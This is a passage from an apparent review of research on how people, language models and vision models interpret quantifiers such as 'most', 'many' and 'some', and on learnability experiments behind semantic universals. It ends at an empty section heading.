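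Children also learn "most" late by other measures. *Higher-Order Logical Reasoning in Preschool Children* describes studies in which an experimenter asked English-speaking children for "most" of some items. Up to the age of six, the children showed no sign of treating "most" differently from "blick", a made-up word, although four-year-olds did well with "a" and "all". But according to research that van Benthem and Icard cite, 11-month-old infants can compare proportions, and preferred 50 out of 100 to 100 out of 500. Children thus seem to have some grasp of proportion years before they connect it with the word.

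*Quantifier comprehension is linked to linguistic rather than to numerical skills*, a study of children with Down syndrome and Williams syndrome, supports this view with the finding in its title. Katsos and colleagues suggest that "most" might be hard because a child has to pick out the restrictor and then compare two numbers, while "some" only requires finding one thing that belongs to both sets. Their test cannot separate the two demands of "most", because all five objects were of the kind the noun named.

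### Estimating and pairing off

An adult who knows what "most" means can check whether a sentence with "most" is true by counting or estimating two numbers, or by pairing things off, as in the definition that Walsh uses. The correct answer is the same for each method, so only the pattern of errors and response times can indicate which one a person uses.

Estimation should become less accurate as the two numbers get closer in proportion. People and many animals have an approximate number system, which lets them judge roughly how many things there are without counting. It follows Weber's law, under which how well one can distinguish two quantities depends on their ratio. Telling 7 from 8 is about as hard as telling 14 from 16, and much harder than telling 7 from 14. A typical adult correctly chooses the larger of two sets 75 per cent of the time when the ratio is about 8 to 7 (1.14).

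Pairing should depend on the layout instead. Pairing is easy if each blue dot has a yellow dot beside it, and hard if all the blue dots are on one side of the display. In 2009 the philosopher Paul Pietroski and colleagues used this difference in an experiment on "most". They showed people blue and yellow dots for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for counting, and asked whether most of the dots were, for example, yellow. People behaved as if they were estimating, even in some displays where another strategy would have worked better.

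Van Benthem and Icard call this evidence convincing, and it weakens the link between the automata and human performance. People who estimate two quantities at a glance do not go through the dots one by one, so they need no stack. They may still count when they have several seconds, as in the brain-imaging study. Wording may also matter. According to studies that van Benthem and Icard describe, "all" and "every" lead people to think about a group as a whole, while "each" leads them to think about its members one at a time, much as an automaton processes them.

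### The same experiment on a visual network

Kuhnle and Copestake (2018), in *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models*, repeated the experiment with FiLM, the network that had accurately judged quantifier captions about coloured shapes. They trained it on about 500,000 captions with many determiners and numbers, until it was 98.9 per cent accurate. They then tested it on "more than half" and "less than half", in new scenes with just two kinds of object. The objects were placed at random, in mixed pairs, or with one kind on each side.

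| Ratio of the two kinds | Random | Mixed pairs | One kind on each side |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1:2 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 2:3 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3:4 | 97% | 96% | 92% |
| 5:6 | 91% | 90% | 81% |
| 7:8 | 85% | 82% | 72% |

Accuracy fell steadily as the numbers of the two kinds of object became more equal. It was 75 per cent at a ratio of about 1.11 for random and paired scenes and 1.16 for separated ones, close to the human figure of 1.14. Pairing the objects did not improve accuracy, although it should have if the network matched them one to one. Separating them lowered accuracy, but another copy of the network, trained only on captions with "half", showed no consistent disadvantage in separated scenes. Accuracy was similar when both kinds of object covered the same total area, so the network was not simply comparing amounts of colour.

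Kuhnle and Copestake conclude that the network had developed something like an approximate number system. They argue that it didn't do badly on close ratios just because few of its training scenes had them. If that were the cause, they would expect a more sudden decline than the one they found, and a steeper one for the network trained on fewer captions with "half", which they did not find.

The decline suggests estimation, but other procedures could also produce it. Kuhnle and Copestake doubt that behaviour alone can rule out pairing. A network that counted exactly but sometimes misidentified an object would also do worse near a tie. With eight red shapes and seven blue ones, mistaking one red shape for blue reverses the majority, whereas with ten red and five blue it takes three such mistakes.

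One way to separate these explanations is to keep the ratio fixed and increase the numbers. Weber's law predicts the same accuracy for 2:3 as for 6:9. If the errors come from misidentifying individual objects, accuracy should tend to be higher for 6:9, because the larger group leads by three objects instead of one and random mistakes in both directions partly cancel out. Kuhnle and Copestake included such multiples in their scenes but reported a single score for each ratio.

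They also argue that a network with a fixed sequence of steps cannot learn to count exactly, because counting requires repetition. This argument does not extend to comparison in transformers, which can determine exactly which of two kinds is more numerous by taking a single average. The thresholds may also be close partly by coincidence, because the human figure comes from people with normal vision and limited time, while the network's figure could change with its size or training.

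The network's errors near a tie were hardly errors of composition, because the restrictor in "more than half the shapes are red" was every shape in the picture, and the network was nearly perfect when one kind clearly outnumbered the other.

### Do language models miscount or miscompose?

A language model may misjudge "most dogs are black" because it miscounted or because it counted the wrong things. Recent studies of counting inside language models show that both failures occur, though they do not test "most".

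Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, hid between one and 20 short records in a long text and asked models how many there were. When the models answered directly, their accuracy fell sharply as the number of records rose. In texts of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), median accuracy across 12 pairs of models was 100 per cent for three records, 30 per cent for ten and zero for 20. Letting the models reason in writing first raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all record counts and text lengths up to 20,000 tokens.

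The researchers traced this difference to two ways of finding the records. Without written reasoning, certain attention heads attended to all the records at once and combined the information. Switching off these heads in Qwen3-8B changed its counts by 54.5 per cent on average, compared with 4 per cent for other heads in the same layers. With written reasoning, the model attended to one record after another and kept a running count. The researchers could identify which item it had reached from its internal activity 98 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent without written reasoning.

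Finding records one by one resembles the procedure of the automata, but the chance of missing at least one grows with the number of records. A model with a 2 per cent chance of missing each record will list all of three records 94 per cent of the time, but all of 20 only 67 per cent of the time. For "most", such misses would matter mainly when the numbers of black dogs and other dogs were close, as long as the model missed both kinds at the same rate.

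A model can give a wrong count even when it encodes the right one internally. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked five small models how often "apple" occurred in a list that was just "apple" written ten times. Three of them gave wrong answers, such as 8 or 14, although a simple program could read the correct number from their internal activity at nearly every layer. In each of the three, a component near the end of the network replaced the correct number with a wrong one, and switching off that component changed the answer.

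This is good evidence about where the wrong answer came from, but weaker evidence that the models had counted apples. Venkatesh trained and tested the program on lists of either one repeated word or only different words, and the model had to count every word. The correct answer was therefore always the length of the list, and the program may have been reading that length.

Venkatesh's other task requires the model to separate one kind of thing from another. With "banana" in fifth place and nine apples around it, all five models miscounted the apples, including the two that had counted ten apples correctly. One of these two answered 10, the total number of words, and the other answered 8. Both answered 0 when every word was "banana", so they were not simply ignoring the noun, but they failed to use it to leave out a single item in the middle of the list. This is close to a failure to pick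 out the restrictor. These are small models from 2024, and larger ones may not share the problem.

Some errors with determiners do not involve counting. The vision-language models that rejected "all" after reading that 20 of 20 blocks were red had already been given both numbers. The same method would work for "most", using numbers that are easy to compare but give a different answer if the model compares the wrong sets. Suppose a model reads that there are ten dogs, nine of them black, and 90 cats, 30 of them black. "Most dogs are black" is clearly true. A model that ignored the noun would answer "false" because only 39 of the 100 animals are black, and a model that swapped the restrictor and the scope would answer "false" because only nine of the 39 black animals are dogs.

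If the model gets this right but fails when it has to find the same animals in a long list, the likely cause is retrieval or counting. As with nested sentences, asking about the parts first (here, the number of black dogs and the number of other dogs) would narrow down the cause.

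## Vague quantifiers and the limits of fixed truth conditions

If nine of ten dogs are black, most of them are black. Whether many are black is less clear, because nine dogs are a lot for a household but not for a city. A model that found the right dogs and counted them correctly could still apply "many", "few" or "a few" differently from a person, and people disagree about these words too.

### How expectations move the cut-off

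Quantifiers such as "many" are vague, which means that they have borderline cases. Semanticists can still define "many As are Bs" as |A ∩ B| > n, where n depends on the context, but they then have to explain how the context determines n. Someone with "many children" probably has four to seven, as Schöller and Franke (2015) observe in *Semantic values as latent parameters*, but seven points would not be many for a professional basketball team.

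One account compares the actual number with the number people expected. According to *Semantic values as latent pragmatic parameters*, Clark tentatively suggested this in 1991, and Fernando and Kamp formalised it in 1996. On their account, "Joseph eats many burgers" means that he eats more than expected, where the expectation is a probability distribution over possible numbers of burgers.

A single rule can then produce different cut-offs. Suppose a number counts as "many" if at least 90 per cent of comparable cases fall below it. Four children are many if nine families in ten have fewer, and 125 points are many if nine teams in ten score fewer. In *How many manys?*, Schöller and Franke fitted computational models to data and concluded that one fixed threshold of this kind could cover the use of "many" for both absolute numbers and proportions.

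On this account "many" is not quantitative, because the sizes of the four regions do not determine whether the sentence is true. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025), in *VAQUUM*, point out that nobody would say there were many people at a conference of 20, but 20 toddlers there might well be many. Once expectations fix n, though, a speaker evaluates "many" in the same way as "more than n", by finding the As, finding which of them are Bs, and counting those. Two speakers can therefore do all of this correctly and disagree only about n.

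"Few" and "a few" can describe similar numbers, but "a few people were at the party" draws attention to those who came, while "few people were at the party" draws attention to those who stayed away.

### Truth and the choice of a word

People do not use a word equally often in all the situations where it is true. "Some of the dogs are black" is true even if all of them are, but it suggests that not all are. Semanticists call this inference a scalar implicature. It is not part of the truth condition, because a speaker can withdraw it without contradiction by adding "in fact all of them are".

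In *Probabilistic pragmatics explains gradience and focality in natural language quantification*, van Tiel, Franke and Sauerland asked 600 people to complete the sentence "___ of the circles are red" for pictures of 432 red and black circles. Each word was most common in one part of the range where it is true, and gradually less common on either side. Some psychologists take such patterns to show that "most" has no sharp truth condition, only a typical case (perhaps around 75 per cent) and degrees of resemblance to it.

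Van Tiel and colleagues compared that theory with one that gives each word a sharp threshold and adds an account of how speakers choose. The chance of choosing a word is proportional to two factors multiplied together:

- its salience, or how easily it comes to mind
- the probability that a listener who knew only that the sentence was true would guess the right number (raised to a power, taken as 1 below)

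With this account of choice added, sharp thresholds explained the data as well as typical cases did. This shows that gradual use is compatible with sharp truth conditions, but it does not confirm the textbook definitions, because the thresholds were estimated from the data.

The same formula shows how a model could relate the two sets correctly and still choose a different word from the one people would choose. Suppose that six of ten dogs are black and a speaker must choose between "some" and "most". "Some" is true of any number from one to ten, so a listener would guess six with probability 1/10. "Most" is true of any number from six to ten, so the probability would be 1/5.

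| Speaker | Weight of "some" | Weight of "most" | Usual choice |
|---|:---:|:---:|---|
| Model: both words equally salient | 1 × 1/10 | 1 × 1/5 | "most", two times in three |
| Person: "some" four times as salient | 4 × 1/10 | 1 × 1/5 | "some", two times in three |

A person and a model describe the same ten dogs, of which six are black and four are not. Both have these counts and use the standard definitions of the quantifiers. A tester who treated the person's choice of quantifier as the right answer would usually mark the model wrong, even though all its descriptions were true.

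The formula also yields the implicature from "some" to "not all". If all ten dogs are black, "all" becomes available with a weight of 1, and a speaker who finds the three words equally salient says "some" only one time in 13. A listener who hears "some" can therefore infer that "all" is probably false.

### Reasoning models and "not all"

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, found that how much a model reasons before answering affects whether it infers "not all" from "some". They told models that a speaker had said "some boys play" and asked whether the speaker believed that not all boys play. They varied only how much each model reasoned in writing, leaving its weights unchanged.

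Full-length reasoning made 30 of 40 open models less likely to use the stronger reading of "some", "or", or both. GPT-5 read "some" as "not all" 20.6 percentage points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. By contrast, more reasoning made this reading 8.9 points more common in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It also made the reading more common in Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the answer options were "yes" and "no", but not when there were three options.

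Qwen3-8B chose the "not all" reading 37.2 points more often with 128 tokens of reasoning than with none, but 21.8 points less often with 1,024 tokens. Kou and colleagues conclude that models first consider the stronger reading and later cancel it. Both readings relate the boys to those who play, so this shift is not evidence for or against composition.

A model's agreement with people can be equally uninformative. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got every "some, not all" item right without seeing the sentence that was supposed to support the inference. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a test restricted to "some" and "all" may overstate a model's ability, because word pairs differ in how strongly the weaker word suggests that the stronger one does not apply.

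An implicature may also explain why a model seems to get an inference wrong. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), mathematicians agreed that working through "numerous examples" entails working through "two examples", but language models did not classify this as an entailment. The models may have interpreted "two" as "exactly two", as people often do.

### What drives judgements about images

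Wong and colleagues collected human ratings of vague quantifiers, whereas the makers of some early image datasets had given such words fixed thresholds. They asked 203 native English speakers to rate on a slider how accurately sentences such as "there are many apples in the image" described photographs. The sentences used "few", "a few", "some", "many", "a lot of" or no quantifier. The 20,300 ratings cover 1,089 images, spread evenly over counts from two to 100.

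The number of objects affected the ratings most. As it rose, ratings went up for "many" and "a lot of", and down for "few", "a few" and, less steeply, "some". The share of the image that the objects covered and their usual size in real life had much smaller effects. A statistical model that included these three factors and allowed for differences between raters and between kinds of object explained about half of the variation in the ratings.

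"There are some apples in the image" is true whether the image shows three apples or 80, so the lower ratings for "some" at high counts reflect judgements about word choice, even though the question was about accuracy.

Wong and colleagues then tested five vision-language models from 2023 and 2024 in three ways. They measured the probability each model gave each sentence as a description of the amount, asked the models to rate the sentence's accuracy from 0 to 100, and offered all six sentences as a multiple-choice question. The table shows the correlation between four models' probabilities and the human ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

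| Model | "Few", as a description | "Few", multiple choice | "Many", as a description | "Many", multiple choice |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| InstructBLIP | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Molmo | 0.16 | 0.26 | −0.17 | 0.28 |

Molmo's use of "many" followed people's in one format and went against it in another. When asked for ratings, the two LLaVA models accepted "some" regardless of the count, which fits its definition better than the human ratings do. In the multiple-choice test, the same models treated "some" much like "few". Conclusions about how these models interpret "some" therefore depend on the test format.

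The sentences were also weak tests of composition. "There are many apples in the image" requires a model to find the apples and judge how many there are, but everything the model is shown is in the image, so the scope ("in the image") excludes nothing.

### People and models in six languages

Montero and colleagues compared word choice in English, Greek, Russian, Spanish, Italian and Catalan. Forty people in each language saw images of black squares and white circles, 100 shapes in all. They completed "… objects are squares" with "a few", "some", "many" or "most" (or the local equivalents), and estimated the percentage of squares. The researchers also ran the study 40 times on each of five models. Two, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, were reasoning models. The other three, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2, were instruction-tuned without extra training in long chains of reasoning.

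In five of the languages, people used the words for "a few", "some", "many" and "most", in that order, to describe increasingly large shares. In Catalan, the words for "a few" and "some" covered the same range. The reasoning models broadly followed the human order, but only o4-mini distinguished all four words. GLM-4.6V rarely chose "many", and only where it also used "some". The instruction-tuned models generally did not follow the order, although Molmo 2 did in English.

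The instruction-tuned models used "most" most frequently when they estimated the share at 51 to 60 per cent. The reasoning models' use peaked at 51 to 70 per cent, while human use peaked much higher, at 91 to 100 per cent. Montero and colleagues infer that the models have problems with "the concept of quantification itself".

This contrast supports that claim only weakly. "Most" is true of 55 per cent on the standard definition, so the models' answers were true even where people preferred another word. The available options may also partly explain the human peak. They didn't include "all" or "almost all", so someone who saw 95 squares had no better word than "most".

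The instruction-tuned models also underestimated large shares. A model that mistook 90 squares for 55 and correctly called 55 "most" would add to a peak at 51 to 60 per cent. The reasoning models estimated well, so their lower peak is better evidence of a real difference in word choice.

Half of GPT-4o's uses of "most" went with estimates between 40 and 70 per cent, and others went with lower estimates. Whenever the estimate was below half, "most" was false by the model's own figure. These errors suggest a poor grasp of "most", but they are not evidence that GPT-4o can't pick out a restrictor, because the restrictor was every object in the image.

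Human usage also varies between languages. People chose "some" most often when the share was 21 to 30 per cent in English, Spanish and Italian, 31 to 40 in Greek, 11 to 20 in Russian, and no more than 10 in Catalan.

### Did larger models get worse at "few"?

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Rarely a problem?*, tested 22 language models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, on 960 sentences such as these:

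- Most squirrels gather nuts / nails.
- Few squirrels gather nuts / nails.

A model counted as correct if it assigned a higher probability to "nuts" than to "nails" after "most", and the reverse after "few". Larger models generally did better after "most" and worse after "few". No model got both sentences of a pair right more than about 5 per cent of the time. A second version of the test, which added a full stop to rule out continuations such as "few farmers grow crops in the winter", gave similar results.

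People show a similar pattern while they read. In the brain-recording study that supplied the sentences, "crops" was less surprising than "worms" after "few farmers grow", although participants later judged the sentence with "crops" less plausible.

Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, objected that the test measured how typical a word was. When he removed the quantifiers and compared "squirrels gather nuts" with "squirrels gather nails", the scores changed with model size almost as they had with the quantifiers. He also noted that "nails" is one of many things that few squirrels gather, so there is no reason for a model to predict that word in particular.

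The matching curves are consistent with Michaelov and Bergen's conclusion that larger models were following typicality, since a model that ignored "few" would also produce them. The stronger objection is that their test used the wrong criterion. "Few squirrels gather nails" is true, but hardly anyone would write it, so a good predictor of text should not expect it.

Gupta therefore kept the last word fixed and changed the quantifier. "Nuts" should be less probable after "few squirrels gather" than after "most squirrels gather", and the reverse should hold for "nails". Larger models did better on this test, but the best score was only about 61 per cent, compared with about 50 for a model that ignored the quantifier.

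He also compared each quantified phrase with the same phrase without a quantifier, and found that larger models did better with "few" but worse with "most". The result for "most" is doubtful, because "squirrels gather nuts" is already a generalisation. *Generics are puzzling* (Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues, 2024) notes that linguists traditionally analyse such sentences as containing an unpronounced operator similar to "most". Adding the word "most" therefore does not necessarily make "nuts" more likely.

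Researchers do not seem to have repeated either test on current models. The nearest later evidence comes from Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues, who tested three Mistral models on sentences written by people. They removed the original quantifier and checked whether "all", "most", "some" or no quantifier made the rest of the sentence easiest to predict. The original did so most often, so these models' predictions depend on the quantifier, but the study did not include "few".

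### Plural sentences that seem neither true nor false

"The hearts were red" has no vague word, but it doesn't fit a simple division into true and false well either. If three of five hearts were red, people often judge both this sentence and "the hearts weren't red" to be neither completely true nor completely false. In terms of regions, "the As are B" is true if no A lies outside B, false if no A lies inside B, and neither if As lie in both places. "All the hearts were red" has no such gap and is false when only three of the five were red.

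In *Neither True nor False* (October 2026), Nakshbandi, An and colleagues gave seven open language models 100 scenarios of this kind. The models had to answer "true", "false" or "neither".

| Sentence, when only some hearts were red | Expected answer | How often models gave it |
|---|---|:---:|
| The hearts were red | neither | 40% on average |
| The hearts weren't red | neither | 8% on average |
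| All the hearts were red | false | 96–100% |
| Not all the hearts were red | true | 99–100% |

No model answered "neither" to both of the first two sentences in more than 15 per cent of scenarios. When the researchers explained the rule in the prompt, Yi-1.5 gave that answer in 56 per cent of scenarios, up from 1 per cent, but Llama-3.1 called both sentences false in 99 per cent, up from 54 per cent.

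In 92 per cent of the cases where the models called "the hearts were red" false, their written reasoning had restated it as a claim about all the hearts. They had identified the condition for the sentence to be true, but then mistakenly treated "not true" as "false". If the only options were to accept or reject a sentence, most of these answers would match those of adults, who usually reject both.

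The models also distinguished "the hearts weren't red" from "not all the hearts were red", which required working out what the negation applied to. This is modest evidence of composition, but it does not show that the models could separate the hearts from other things, since each scenario mentioned only one group. The models had seven to nine billion parameters and dated from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may handle the gap better.

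### Testing composition without an agreed cut-off

A different choice between true words, or a different value of n, shows a model's preferences. An answer counts against composition only if it is wrong for every reasonable cut-off, or if the model's own cut-off moves when it should not. GPT-4o met the first condition when it used "most" for shares it judged to be below half, although the fault may lie in its definition of "most". The lower peaks for "most", the ratings of "some" and the effect of longer reasoning on "not all" meet neither condition.

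Testers could check the second condition without deciding what "most" means. Suppose a model is shown ten dogs and starts to accept "most dogs are black" when seven of them are black. If testers then add ten black cats, a model that uses the noun should still start to accept the sentence at seven black dogs. A model that ignores the noun and requires 70 per cent of all 20 animals to be black would start to accept it at four.

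"Many" would work less well in this test because the added cats could change how many black animals one expects to see. This could change the cut-off for "many" even for someone who had combined the two sets correctly.

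## Which meanings are easier to learn

Linguists know of no language with a single-word determiner that means "an even number of" or "at least six or at most two", although English can express both meanings with phrases. Barwise and Cooper proposed in 1981 that every simple determiner is either monotone in its scope or a conjunction of monotone conditions, as "exactly three" means "at least three and at most three". Linguists have also proposed that all simple determiners are quantitative and conservative.

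According to the ease-of-learning hypothesis, semantic universals hold because the meanings that satisfy them are easier to learn, and languages tend to give single words to meanings that people learn easily. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2019), in *Learnability and semantic universals*, contrast this with an older argument that universals help children by leaving them fewer meanings to consider. The older argument cannot explain why languages have these universals and not others, since any restriction would shorten the search. Even without the restriction, a child may quickly reject the excluded meanings. In a 2013 simulation by Piantadosi and colleagues, limiting the learner to conservative meanings did not make determiners much easier to learn.

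To test the newer hypothesis, researchers have to compare how hard individual meanings are to learn. Adults are awkward subjects because they already speak a language whose determiners satisfy the universals, so Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik used neural networks with no earlier training.

### Networks learning invented determiners

Their networks were LSTMs, which process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory. Each item was an object, coded by the region it belonged to. With dogs as the restrictor and black things as the scope, the codes are:

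| Object | Region | Code |
|---|---|:---:|
| Black dog | A ∩ B | 1 0 0 0 |
| Dog that is not black | A − B | 0 1 0 0 |
| Black cat | B − A | 0 0 1 0 |
| Cat that is not black | neither | 0 0 0 1 |

Two more digits identified the determiner, 1 0 for one and 0 1 for the other. The network had no other information about the determiner, so the label worked like an invented word. After a sequence of up to 20 objects, the network gave a probability that the sentence was true. Training then adjusted its weights to make the right answer more probable.

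Each network learned two meanings at once, one that satisfied a universal and one that violated it. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik repeated each experiment 30 times with new starting weights and new examples, half of them true for each meaning. They recorded when in training accuracy on unseen sequences passed 95 per cent and, on average, stayed above it.

| Satisfies the universal | Violates it | Learned first |
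|---|---|---|
| at least 4 | at least 6 or at most 2 | at least 4 |
| at most 3 | at least 6 or at most 2 | at most 3 |
| at least 3 | the first 3 | at least 3 |
| at least 3 | the last 3 | at least 3 |
| not all | not only | no significant difference |
| most | more As than Bs | no significant difference |

The first two rows concern monotonicity, the next two quantitativity, and the last two conservativity. In each of the first four rows, a difference this large would occur by chance alone less than once in ten million times.

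"The first 3" is true if the first three dogs in the sequence are black. It is not quantitative, because reordering the dogs can change the answer. LSTMs tend to lose information from early in a long sequence, and this might have been the only reason "the first 3" was hard to learn. The researchers therefore added "the last 3", which was even harder to learn. Many runs never reached 95 per cent on "the last 3", so the researchers lowered the threshold to 93 per cent for that comparison. They also dropped one of the 30 runs with "the first 3", because it had not reached the threshold when training ended.

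A plausible explanation for the monotonicity result is that a small miscount has fewer places to cause an error. As the number of black dogs rises, the answer for "at least 4" changes once, between three and four, while the answer for "at least 6 or at most 2" changes twice. But the comparison does not show that gaps in a meaning make it harder to learn. "At least 6 or at most 2" is the negation of "between 3 and 5", which has no gap, and a network can learn either one by learning the other and reversing its answers.

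The conservativity experiments were almost certain to give a null result, because the coding had already removed any special role for the restrictor. "Not all dogs are black" is true if the sequence contains the code 0 1 0 0, and "not only dogs are black" is true if it contains 0 0 1 0. These are the same task for a network that starts with no preference among the codes. The last pair is similarly symmetric. There are more As than Bs exactly when A − B is larger than B − A, so the network has to compare the frequencies of two codes, as it does for "most". Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik expected the null result for this reason, and suggest that conservativity comes from the way grammar builds sentence meanings. Their experiments are not evidence for or against that suggestion.

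### Degrees of monotonicity, and convexity

Six pairs of meanings are a small sample. To compare many meanings, researchers need to measure how far a meaning is from being monotone. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, describe a measure based on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a determiner Q, they first find its minimal monotone extension, the narrowest upward monotone meaning that is true wherever Q is true. The degree of monotonicity is the share of the uncertainty about Q that disappears when one knows whether this extension is true:

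degree = (H(Q) − H(Q given its extension)) / H(Q)

Take "exactly three dogs are black" with five dogs, each equally likely to be black or not. There are 32 ways to colour them.

1. Exactly three dogs are black in 10 of the 32 colourings. The uncertainty about a sentence that is true in 10 cases out of 32 is 0.896 bits.
2. The minimal monotone extension is "at least three", which is true in 16 colourings.
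3. If "at least three" is false, "exactly three" is certainly false, and no uncertainty remains. If it is true, "exactly three" is true in 10 of the 16 remaining colourings, which leaves 0.954 bits. The average is 0.477 bits.
4. The degree is (0.896 − 0.477) / 0.896, or 0.47.

The same calculation for other meanings gives:

| Determiner | True for these numbers of black dogs | Degree of upward monotonicity |
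|---|:---:|:---:|
| at least three | 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| three or four | 3, 4 | 0.83 |
| exactly three | 3 | 0.47 |
| an even number of | 0, 2, 4 | 0 |

Zero is even, so the extension of "an even number of" is true whatever the colours are. Knowing that it is true therefore removes no uncertainty, and the upward degree is 0. "At most two" also has an upward degree of 0, although it is perfectly downward monotone. Researchers therefore calculate a downward degree as well, and may report the larger of the two or their average.

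Convexity is a weaker property than monotonicity. A determiner is convex in the scope if, whenever it is true for a set and for a larger set containing it, it is also true for every set in between. "Exactly three" and "three or four" are convex. "An even number of" is not, because it is true of two black dogs and of four but not of three. In the triangle of number pairs, a convex determiner has no gaps between its pluses in any row.

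Every convex determiner is the conjunction of an upward and a downward monotone one, so convexity covers the exception that Barwise and Cooper allowed. The Polish word "kilka" may be an example of this exception. Dictionaries usually define it as "between three and nine", but researchers do not seem to have tested whether the upper limit is part of its meaning or only an implicature.

In 2025 Haberland and Steinert-Threlkeld used the degree of monotonicity to extend the network experiments to a wide range of quantifiers, which they generated with a grammar of mathematical formulas. They measured difficulty by adding up a network's error over a fixed amount of training. The more monotone a quantifier was, the easier it was for both LSTMs and transformers to learn. Convex quantifiers were harder to learn than monotone ones but easier than those with a lower degree of monotonicity.

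This is much better evidence than two hand-picked pairs, although a different grammar would have produced a different sample. A similar pattern appears outside quantifiers. In 2020 Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik trained networks on artificial colour vocabularies, each dividing the space of colours into seven categories. The networks were more accurate when the categories were closer to convex. If the category "green" is convex, any colour between two shades of green also counts as green.

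### From learners to languages

Even if monotone meanings are easier to learn, languages might still have words for harder ones. Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021), in *Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning*, simulated how a preference among learners could change a language over time. Their method resembles the children's game in which players whisper a message from one to the next:

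1. They gave a first generation of ten small networks randomly generated quantifiers, which are very unlikely to be monotone.
2. These networks judged whether their quantifiers were true in a limited number of situations.
3. Each network in the next generation learned a quantifier from one parent's judgements, and then had to judge situations that it had not met in training.
4. The new generation's judgements became the training data for its own children, and so on for 300 generations.

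A child that sees only some of its parent's judgements has to guess the rest, and its guesses reflect what it learns easily. The average degree of monotonicity rose to nearly 1 under many settings for the number of situations and the length of training.

The simulation shows that a preference in individual learners can be enough to produce monotone quantifiers, but it is less clear how strong that preference must be. In earlier work on learners that follow the rules of probability, the result depended on how they chose among hypotheses. The language came to reflect their initial preferences without amplifying them if they picked hypotheses at random in proportion to their probability, but small preferences grew over the generations if they always picked the most probable one. No comparable result exists for neural networks, so a slight preference in the networks might have had a large effect.

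The simulated networks also never used their quantifiers to communicate. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) describe separate work in which languages that balanced simplicity and informativeness well had more monotone quantifiers. They call such accounts "how-possibly" explanations, because each identifies a process that could produce the universal but doesn't show that actual languages went through it.

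### Adults learning "gleeb"

Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik (2026), in *Adult learning of a novel quantifier tracks semantic universals*, taught 372 adult English speakers the invented word "gleeb", using one of eight meanings for each participant. On each trial, participants saw a row of up to eight shapes with a sentence such as "gleeb of the squares are red", judged whether the sentence was true, and were told whether they were right. After 84 such trials, they judged 12 more without feedback.

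The last column of the table gives the share of participants who got at least 10 of the final 12 right, which the researchers counted as better than guessing.

| Meaning of "gleeb" | Average accuracy | Participants above chance |
|---|:---:|:---:|
| at least 3 | 81% | 51% |
| at most 2 | 67% | 30% |
| between 3 and 6 | 67% | 22% |
| an even number | 58% | 22% |
| the first 3 | 70% | 24% |
| the last 3 | 70% | 23% |
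| not all | 67% | 43% |
| not only | 53% | 4% |

Participants were significantly more accurate with "at least 3" than with "at most 2", "between 3 and 6", "an even number", "the first 3" or "the last 3". They were also significantly more accurate with "not all" than with "not only". Ramotowska and colleagues conclude that all three universals affect learning.

Participants showed an advantage for only one of the two monotone meanings, the upward monotone "at least 3". They did not do significantly better with the downward monotone "at most 2" than with the non-monotone "between 3 and 6" or "an even number". The LSTMs, however, had also learned the downward monotone meaning faster than the non-monotone meaning it was compared with.

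Ramotowska and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned "at most 2" but had trouble applying it to displays with no shapes of the right colour. Participants judged these displays correctly only half the time for "at most 2" and "an even number", which are true of them, but 87 per cent of the time for the other two meanings in that comparison, which are false of them. Other experiments have also found that people are slow and make mistakes when a sentence is true because nothing has the property.

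The participants' knowledge of English may have influenced the results. Asked afterwards what "gleeb" meant, many gave an ordinary word such as "most", "some" or "all". Such a guess, even if wrong, helps more with some meanings than others. Someone who thought "gleeb" meant "some" would answer correctly for seven of the nine possible numbers of red shapes (zero, and three to eight) if it meant "at least 3", but for only four if it meant "an even number". A guess of "none" would also be right for seven of the nine if the meaning was "at most 2". English has simple words that approximate the monotone meanings, so people could seem to learn these meanings more easily without having a general preference for them.

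The researchers chose displays on which common English words would not give perfect scores. They also divided participants into those who described the meaning correctly, those who proposed a wrong determiner and those who proposed none. Accuracy still differed between meanings, and the size of the difference did not vary significantly between these groups. This does not fully answer the worry, because a wrong determiner that gives mostly correct answers would help only the participants who proposed one.

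The adjustment also changed some of the results. "Between 3 and 6" was now easier to learn than "an even number", which supports a separate role for convexity. "At least 3" no longer had a significant advantage over "the first 3" or "the last 3", so the evidence on quantitativity is weak. "Not all" was still easier than "not only". Ramotowska had found no difference between the two in an earlier experiment without "of the", so the advantage may come from the grammar of the sentence.

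The phrases' frequency in English does not explain the overall pattern. "Between 3 and 6" and "an even number of" are rare, but meanings that satisfied the universals still had an advantage after the researchers took frequency into account.

Testing animals rules out the influence of a language the learner already knows. In a 2019 study, baboons learned rules about quantities more easily when the rules were convex, meaning they had no gaps, and learned monotone and other convex rules equally easily. Adults in a similar experiment with five circles learned rules such as "three, four or five are red" faster than rules with a gap, such as "one, two or four are red". The preference for convex meanings therefore seems to be older than language. The evidence for an additional preference for monotone meanings comes mostly from people and neural networks.

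### Do language models prefer upward meanings?

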